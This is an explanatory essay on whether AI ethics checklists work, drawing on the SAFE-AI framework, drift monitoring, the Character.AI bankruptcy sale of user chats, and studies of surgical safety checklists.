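### SAFE-AI and short development cycles

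Another approach is to make the checks part of developers' ordinary work. Many software teams work in short cycles called sprints, which often last two weeks and end with a review of what the team has built. Nemteanu and colleagues' SAFE-AI framework places ethical checks inside these sprints. It is meant for small and medium-sized firms that make medical AI and have no ethics staff.

The framework has four phases: discovery, assessment, development and monitoring. In discovery, the team asks whether its work uses regulated data and whether it could affect anyone outside the firm. If it could, the team writes a card for each ethical risk and adds it to the same list of tasks as the programming, with an owner and conditions for finishing it. A card on gender bias, for example, contains four analyses:

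- how well the training data represent each gender
- whether the balance is similar in the data for training and testing
- how well the model performs for each gender
- whether outcomes such as referral rates differ by gender

The last analysis reaches beyond the model, because a referral also depends on the clinicians and procedures around it.

In the assessment phase, the team sets conditions for release with clinicians and patients, and works out what the error rates mean for people. Nemteanu and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency department where a triage tool makes about 23 of 152 non-urgent patients wait longer each day. The delays harm about nine people a year, nearly all of them older patients, while the freed capacity prevents about 25 other harms. A manager could understand that summary without knowing statistics, and the team could recalculate it after each update to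 see who gained and who lost.

During development, people with authority over the product decide whether it is good enough to release. The team also pairs each version of the model with a version of the surrounding software, so only tested combinations reach users. After release, the team runs automated checks for changes in the data, the model's accuracy and its fairness. The team treats any change to the model as a new version and measures it against the original criteria.

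The product owner and the technical lead decide whether to reopen the checks, in consultation with the rest of the team. They will know about retraining but may not know that the clinic has changed its rota, so the clinic needs a named contact at the supplier and a duty to report such changes. There is another gap at the start, where research and internal tools that don't affect patients can skip the remaining steps. If the firm later sells one of those tools to a hospital, the tool will have no cards. Nemteanu and colleagues recognise that internal projects can carry outside risks, but someone has to notice when a project begins to carry them.

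The evidence for SAFE-AI so far concerns its design. A small company, ethics specialists and academics developed it over 20 weeks, with comments from clinicians and regulatory experts, but nobody tried it on a live product. A pilot is planned on two projects, a tool for organising workflows and a system for processing data. It will record the hours each phase takes, count the fairness measures and survey the staff. Good results would show that a small firm can carry out the process, but not that it makes patients safer. Nemteanu and colleagues also propose before-and-after studies of medical products, which could test SAFE-AI's effects on fairness.

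### What repeated checking costs

SAFE-AI's designers estimate that it adds between one and seven hours to a sprint. Planning takes about an hour, and the analyses take up to six more. With 26 two-week sprints a year, the annual total is 26 to 182 hours. The designers argue that teams already do much of this work informally, such as investigating odd results. That may be true of a careful team, but for a firm that has never compared its model's errors between groups, nearly all of those hours would be new work.

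The time the clinic itself spends on checks depends on how many questions each event reopens. Suppose its checklist has 30 questions and each takes 20 minutes to answer with evidence, so a full review takes ten hours. If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the full review each time would take 120 hours a year. If each update reopens only eight questions, the monthly checks take 32 hours a year, and two full reviews bring the total to 52.

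Automated alerts reduce the work only if people still read them. Suppose the clinic runs 20 monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It can expect one false alarm a month, and if the checks are independent, 64% of months will have at least one. If a check must fail two months in a row before it sends an alert, false alarms fall to about one every 20 months, provided errors are also independent from month to month. But a real problem then continues for another month before anyone is alerted. That delay is acceptable for a small change in the mix of patients, but not when an urgent patient has gone unseen.

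The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Nemteanu and colleagues suggest an alert when accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%, or when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25. The PSI measures how far incoming data have moved from a reference period. For each category, one takes its share of records now (*a*) and its share then (*e*), and adds up the results of this formula:

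> (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose 10% of the clinic's records mentioned chest pain at launch, and the receptionist's habit of typing it for frightened patients doubles that share to 20%. Comparing the shares of records with and without chest pain to those at launch gives a PSI of 0.08, far below the threshold. The share mentioning chest pain would have to roughly triple from its launch level to set off the alert.

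A sample log in the SAFE-AI paper has a similar problem. Over five monthly entries, the invented model's accuracy falls from 86% to 68%, but its PSI never exceeds 0.19. An alert based on the PSI alone would not have gone off while the model failed. The third entry has a warning flag next to the note "Stable", a mistake someone could easily make in a real log. The replacement model appears a month after the failure, and the log doesn't record what users relied on in between.

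The clinic should therefore measure things close to the losses it wants to prevent, such as how many patients with a confirmed emergency waited more than ten minutes. Each alert needs an owner and a planned response. If nobody would act differently after an alert, the clinic should remove it. But an alarm for a serious fault may be worth keeping even if it has never sounded, and the clinic can test it by causing the fault on purpose, for instance by unplugging the monitor.

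### What happened to Character.AI's users

Designers give retirement much less thought than monitoring. *An artificial intelligence life cycle* (De Silva and Alahakoon, 2022) divides the work into 19 stages, grouped into design, development and deployment. SAFE-AI ends with monitoring, and Lu and colleagues write only one sentence about the decision to abandon a system. The bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when a system's owner fails.

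Character.AI's users talked with AI characters, often for weeks or months, and the company stored every exchange. After Disney took on some of its engineers and intellectual property, the user data became the main asset left for creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company planned to sell its platform along with the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

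Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that each chat was linked to the user's profile, internet address and any risk score the company had assigned. The company presumably scored users to help protect people, but the scores were now for sale with the rest of the data.

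On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected in court. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could resell the data. In its policy, the company had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous". The office also asked for a record of earlier versions and how the company had told users about changes.

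The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer confidential until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million and won the auction with a bid of over $32 million.

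In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep the platform running, and that user data will move with it so people can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and associated data will not move. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December and completion expected around the end of the month.

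Leaving out under-18s meets one of the coalition's main demands, but the boundary is hard to draw. A 19-year-old who used the service at 16 has an adult account that includes conversations from when they were a minor. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the states argued that the law also bars the sale of chats that users created as minors. Children who gave a false age may be registered as adults. The company's announcement also leaves unclear who will hold the excluded data and whether anyone will delete it.

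The sale also includes the company's AI models. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should first find out how the company built them, because they may be based on data the company had no right to collect or use. If a model learned from children's chats, removing those chats from the sale would not remove what the model had learned.

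Deleting everything would leave creditors with less money and take chat histories away from adults who value them. Letting each person choose before the transfer would be fairer, but TechSpot reports that the plan the states opposed gave users no way to delete their data first.

### Questions for the planning stage

The auction was scheduled for 50 days after the bankruptcy filing, which left little time to decide what should happen to 21 million accounts. A checklist should have included the following questions before the first user signed up.

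| Problem in the sale | Question at the planning stage | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| The company had kept every chat | How long does each kind of record need to exist, and what deletes it? | A log of automatic deletions |
| Current age doesn't identify every child's chat | Can we find and remove everything a person wrote before turning 18? | A trial on a copy of the database |
| Users had a policy that officials found ambiguous | What happens to the data if the company is sold or fails, and do users know? | Each version of the policy, with proof of how users learned of it |
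| The proposed terms did not bind the buyer to the old policy | Which duties will bind a new owner, and who can enforce them? | Legal advice and the wording of the contracts |
| The models were for sale too | Which data trained each version of the model, and may we transfer it? | A registry that matches models with their data |
| Risk scores were attached to chats | Which labels does the system give people, and when do they expire? | A list of labels with deletion dates |
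| Users could not delete their data before the transfer | How much notice will people get, and how can they copy or delete their records? | A working tool and a minimum notice period |
| The company was short of both time and money | Who will carry out the shutdown, and who will pay? | A named outside person and money set aside |

These questions are easier to write in hindsight, but no one needed to foresee this particular bankruptcy to ask them. Start-ups often fail or change hands, and a company that invites people to confide in a chatbot can expect to hold sensitive records.

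Answers that are only promises deserve little weight. Character.AI had made a promise, and the proposed sale terms would have let a buyer ignore it. Outside pressure also comes late. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract the company filed in November contained none of them. Automatic deletion is safer than relying on promises or outside pressure, because a bankrupt company can't sell records it has already deleted.

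### Switching off the triage tool

The clinic's supplier could fail in the same way, so the clinic's contract with it should cover the planning questions. An orderly shutdown also creates hazards. Without the model's scores, the escalation rule never applies, and a nurse who relies on it may wait for a prompt that won't come. The clinic has to write a new rule, perhaps based on symptoms and blood pressure, before it switches off the model.

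Staff may also have lost the ability to order a queue without scores. The clinic can check by using the old procedure for one quiet morning every few months, with an experienced doctor watching. This also prepares staff for a day when the supplier's service stops without warning.

Deleting the tool's records protects patients' privacy, but a patient may complain about a delay months after the shutdown. To answer, the clinic needs the patient's score, the model version and what the nurse did. It could keep those three items until the time for complaints has passed and delete the rest at once, unless the law requires it to keep more. The supplier should confirm in writing what it has deleted, including copies it used for retraining. The last deletion will fall due long after the tool has gone, so the clinic should assign it to someone, with a date, before the people who ran the project move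 on.

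## Whether using a checklist changes anything

The clinic has about 30 questions, evidence for each answer, and a table of events that reopen the questions. This helps patients only if somebody acts differently because of it. Judging whether the list works requires finding out three things, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

| Question | A good result at the clinic |
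|---|---|
| Is the list usable? | The practice manager finishes it in ten hours, and a colleague working separately gives similar answers |
| Does it change what people do? | The clinic starts telling nurses about new model versions, which it would not have done without the list |
| Does it reduce harm? | Fewer patients with a confirmed emergency wait more than ten minutes |

People may find a checklist easy to fill in but change nothing. They may also change what they do without reducing harm, for instance if nurses spend so long recording their decisions that the queue gets longer.

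### What researchers have evaluated

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 responsible AI tools. Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative studies of usability in a laboratory setting. They rarely examined whether a tool achieved its designers' goal, which was usually to change how people develop and deploy AI.

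Berman and colleagues call a tool effective to the extent that using it causes the desired outcome in a particular setting. For example, a form for documenting datasets should make people less likely to misuse the data. Watching ten engineers fill in the form can show whether they understand it, but finding out whether it works requires estimating how much the data would have been misused at the same company without it.

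Usability studies are much easier to run, and some researchers complain that journals and conferences expect one even when it doesn't suit the tool. Many ethical goals also have no agreed measure of success, because people dispute what counts as fair. The scoping study covered only public documents, so companies may have better unpublished evidence, but that wouldn't help a clinic choosing a checklist.

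The evidence is similar in health. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) examined 17 earlier reviews of practical approaches to AI ethics, eight of them specifically about health. One review found that fewer than a third of approaches directly addressed how to judge whether an organisation had implemented them successfully. Another found that none of the developers had explained how they ensured that their approach was valid, reliable and relevant. Several of the reviews probably cover the same tools, so they aren't 17 independent sources of evidence.

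Kijewski and colleagues also found few tools for monitoring and other late stages, and several reasons why organisations don't use the tools that exist. Many of the tools require skills and staff time that small firms lack, and in one review more than 80% of toolkits had no material teaching people how to apply them in an organisation.

Newer work has not clearly narrowed this gap in the evidence. Deng and colleagues' review covers mostly interview studies, and an interview can't show what a team would have done without a tool. The recent papers on E-LENS and SAFE-AI report no measured effects, and the trials of the Responsible AI Question Bank had no comparison group. These are only a handful of projects, so a good comparison may exist elsewhere.

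### What practitioners hoped for and feared

Microsoft's fairness checklist is a useful case because its designers asked future users what would make it fail. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They conducted 14 interviews, then held two rounds of workshops. Participants suggested changes to a draft list and marked items that would be especially easy or hard. In the second round, they also reacted to storyboards of teams using a checklist well or badly.

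At most of these companies, fairness depended on individuals who happened to care about it. Engineers noticed problems by chance and discussed them with whoever sat nearby. Someone who raised a concern late in a project risked a reputation for holding up the launch, and some participants feared for their careers. They hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns an official part of the work, so that it would no longer seem like a personal complaint.

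Participants also wanted the list to fit the way they already worked, so the researchers arranged it by stage and identified moments when teams already paused. Participants asked for worked examples and guidance too, because many didn't know what a good answer would look like.

Participants mainly feared that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One had seen this happen with security checklists, where people ticked the items and assumed they were safe. Others expected teams to give minimal answers, or to aim for any numerical threshold on the checklist without making the product fairer.

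One participant welcomed a formal process because, in an engineering company, "people will optimize for it and good things will happen". Both the hope and the fear about checklists rest on this habit of optimizing, because the results depend on what the process rewards.

Madaio and colleagues responded by leaving out thresholds and asking teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own criteria for fairness. This makes the list harder to game, but it also makes it harder to fail, because a team can look over its plans for five minutes and a reviewer would have trouble proving that it didn't scrutinize them. Such items therefore need a follow-up question about what the team decided and why.

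The participants thought two kinds of item would be especially difficult: asking people from affected groups for their views, and monitoring fairness after launch. Most thought they lacked the resources to consult affected groups. Teams that tracked speed, revenue and the number of users usually had no process for tracking fairness, even if they had assessed it before release.

The study reports what practitioners expected from a checklist but didn't measure the effects of using one. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so people who already cared about fairness were probably overrepresented. Madaio later co-wrote the scoping study, which calls for evidence of effectiveness that this kind of design work can't supply.

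### The dispute over yes-or-no questions

Madaio and colleagues also objected that most existing checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, which make a complicated decision look like simple compliance. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) prompted a related disagreement with a training module for research ethics committees, which decide whether a study may go ahead. The module, published in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, includes a two-page checklist, a glossary of twelve terms and three invented research projects for practice. They acknowledged that checklists can discourage critical thinking and that ticking every box can create a false impression of ethical "clearance".

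Kinoshita, Wang and colleagues (2026) replied in *Broadening Ethical and Social Perspectives for AI in Healthcare* that a committee has to reach a conclusion, so it must somehow compare and weigh items that have no yes-or-no answer. They pointed to an earlier attempt to quantify people's ethical concerns about AI under eight general themes.

In *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2026), the designers say that their questions are open-ended and give people something to discuss. After a group has identified the issues, its members have the harder task of deciding together, through discussion, which are serious or complex. The designers accept that a score might help a group reach consensus, but insist that it must never be the final word.

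A total score can hide a severe concern. Suppose a committee rates two projects from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe concern) under eight headings. The first gets a 2 under every heading, for a total of 16. The second gets a 5 for safety and a 1 for everything else, for a total of 12. The second project has the better total even though it might kill somebody.

The scoring method that Kinoshita and colleagues cite is also limited because it measures public attitudes. Patients may worry a lot about a computer voice on the phone and not at all about a retraining loop they have never heard of. Their worries are a reason to explain the system better, but they don't show which problem is more dangerous.

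Discussion has weaknesses too, and the reply doesn't address them. A senior doctor can dominate a meeting, and a committee that records only its conclusion leaves later reviewers no reasoning to examine. Kinoshita and colleagues' question about how to compare cases still needs an answer, because applicants can reasonably expect similar decisions on similar projects.

Scores can help if the group uses them to find disagreements. Each member could rate the concerns alone before the meeting, and the group could then discuss first the items whose ratings differ most. If the nurse gives "missing scores" a 5 and the medical director gives it a 1, an average of 3 would hide that the nurse has seen the screen go blank. The group can then record its decision, its reasons and any remaining objections.

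Aucouturier and Grinbaum report that a one-hour session is typically enough to list five to ten questions relevant to a project, but they don't compare this with what a group would produce without the checklist. The invented projects would make that comparison easy to run. A trainer could plant ten known problems in a project, give the checklist to half the groups, and count how many problems each group finds. The trainer should also count trivial concerns, since a checklist that triples their number could make the serious ones harder to spot.

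### A checklist that is incomplete on purpose

Grinbaum's more recent *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, October 2026) offers a "deliberately non-exhaustive" checklist to help people who face a complicated project and don't know where to begin. Its questions follow ALTAI's seven requirements, and users should adapt and add to them.

The training lasts about three hours. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, and then they compare their conclusions. Each group has four tasks:

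1. Identify ethical issues and choose the most serious.
2. Match each issue to one or more of the seven requirements.
3. Select practical measures from a separate collection, or devise new ones.
4. If time remains, look for measures that undermine another requirement, such as detailed logs that improve accountability but expose private data.

Unlike a list of questions alone, these tasks require the group to decide what to do about the problems it recognises. Prégent and Grinbaum respond to the criticism that checklists encourage box-ticking by giving people time to argue and by not expecting them to find every problem. A team can't address every concern equally quickly or thoroughly, so part of the exercise is deciding what to leave for later.

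In the early pilot sessions, participants could identify issues but unexpectedly had trouble matching them to requirements. This is understandable, because one issue can fall under several requirements. Prégent and Grinbaum give the example of software that profiles employees' behaviour, which could raise concerns about privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending on the system and on who is judging.

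The difficulty also affects attempts to measure a checklist's coverage. Two assessors can read the same list and report different gaps if one files a question about profiling under privacy and the other files it under fairness. A simple remedy is to let one question count under several headings and to record the loss it should prevent. Assessors who disagree about the heading may still agree that the question should prevent an employee from being dismissed because of a false alarm.

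A deliberately incomplete list also can't prove that anyone has examined the whole system. The clinic could use one for an afternoon's discussion with its staff, then compare the results with its inventory of parts and connections. If nobody mentioned the security software, the comparison would show the omission.

### What happened when surgeons used a checklist

Large studies have counted deaths before and after hospitals introduced a surgical checklist, but AI ethics has no comparable studies. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through before and after an operation to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. Haynes and colleagues tested it in eight hospitals around the world and published their results in 2009. Hospitals in many countries soon adopted it, and Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report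 publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals. About half took place during a three-month period before the hospital adopted a checklist, and the other half during a three-month period afterwards.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
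|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario, the changes in deaths and complications were small and not statistically significant. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals but not a smaller, still useful one. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

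The lead researchers on both studies debated why their results differed in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Haynes, writing with the surgeon Atul Gawande, argued that the Ontario study included too many minor operations and measured the results too soon. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases, and a fifth were eye operations, which few patients die from.

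The Ontario paper partly answers both objections. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, but this change was also not statistically significant. Longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results.

A better explanation may be how hospitals introduced the checklist. The province required no formal team training, although nearly all the hospitals reported some educational programme. After June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures in an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist summarised in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Similarly, documentation rates in England were very high, but use that made a clinical difference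 was patchy.

The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, surgical deaths were falling anyway, and staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully. By 2019 only one randomised trial had been published, and it covered just two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths, and critics objected that the researchers had excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams did not comply.

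Excluding patients with incomplete checklists can make a checklist look more effective than it is. At one Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole list. But a team treating a patient who is bleeding to death has less time for paperwork, so patients with incomplete lists may have been in greater danger from the start. The same bias could affect studies of AI checklists, because a project with plenty of time and money is more likely to finish its checklist and is probably safer for other reasons.

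Introducing checklists had no overall effect on deaths in South Carolina, but deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and team training. The training may have made the checklist work, or the hospitals that finished the programme may already have been the ones most able to improve. Haynes and Gawande accept that studies like this partly identify "improvers", but argue that even motivated teams need a tool.

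The evidence suggests that a checklist can help a team that has learned to use it, and that requiring hospitals to report completed checklists achieves much less. The evidence can't show how much of the benefit comes from the list itself. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to keep using checklists, because the lists improve teamwork and give nurses a bigger role.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

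Surgeons agree that a death is a bad outcome, and hospitals can count deaths within 30 days of surgery. Many harms from AI take longer to appear, and some victims never learn of them. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system may assume that someone else was better qualified.

There are also far more surgical operations than AI projects, which makes the effect of a checklist easier to test in surgery. Suppose one AI system in ten causes a serious incident in its first year, and a checklist would halve that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 430 systems with the checklist and 430 without. Few organisations launch that many, and the systems would differ from one another much more than knee operations do.

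The questions also differ. "Is this the right patient?" has one correct answer, and everyone in the room knows what to do if the answer is no, but people may not agree on whether a triage tool treats older patients fairly. Madaio and colleagues therefore think structural engineering is a better model. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the people responsible have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could list in advance. But there is little research on whether those checklists work, partly because of the long time spans involved.

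A surgical operation also has a clear end and a single team, whereas the clinic's supplier, nurses and IT manager may never meet, and the model can change the month after they complete the checklist. Berman and colleagues add that medicine and education have a longer history of public oversight than AI development, which has little formal accreditation for its practitioners.

The lessons about implementation transfer more easily. In the 1980s, several airline crashes led researchers to study how pilots used their checklists. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or combined several, and so missed critical actions. A clinic that adopts its supplier's checklist unchanged risks the same behaviour.

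Researchers in South Carolina also surveyed hospital staff about communication and coordination, and found that larger improvements were associated with larger falls in deaths. A clinic has too few emergencies to detect a change in serious injuries, but it can measure an intermediate step, such as how many nurses know about a model update within a week. It could compare that number before and after adding a question about updates to its checklist. If the number doesn't change, the question probably isn't protecting anyone.

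### How to recognise box-ticking

A reviewer usually sees only the completed checklist and must work out whether anyone thought about the answers. Kroll and colleagues warn that some assessment practices are rituals that nobody has shown to be useful. The signs below may mean that the answers got little thought, but each can have an innocent explanation, so they are only reasons to look further.

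| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is favourable | The team fixed the problems first | Earlier answers, with dates |
| One person completed the list in an afternoon | That person had already interviewed everyone | Notes from the nurse and the receptionist |
| The wording matches another project's list | Both systems use the same component | A detail that applies only to this system |
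| One answer covers several questions | The questions overlap | Whether the evidence fits each of them |
| A result only just meets its threshold | Chance | The same measure on new data |
| Nobody disagreed about anything | The system is simple | Two people's separate answers to the same question |
| The answers are older than the current model | The update didn't affect them | Who decided that, and on what grounds |

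The best way to judge a checklist's effect is to look at what the team changed because of it. If careful reviews lead to a change in one project out of five, the chance that 20 in a row would change nothing is only about 1%, so an organisation with that record should suspect that its reviews aren't careful. But it shouldn't set a target for the number of changes, because teams would soon learn to leave in a small fault that they could fix during the review. Reading three or four of the changes is a better test than counting them.

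Rechecking a few answers is also efficient. If nine of the clinic's 30 answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has an 86% chance of finding at least one of them. The reviewer should choose the five after the clinic has finished the checklist, and should watch the work as well as read about it. If the clinic answered that nurses open every patient's file, watching them work for an hour is better evidence than a signed statement.

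As of 2026, outside safety audits of whole AI systems, and of the organisations that run them, are uncommon, and some organisations that deploy AI have no effective safety process for an auditor to examine. The clinic may have to arrange its own review, perhaps by exchanging checklists with a neighbouring clinic that uses a similar tool, because the staff there will know which answers are easy to write in a hurry.
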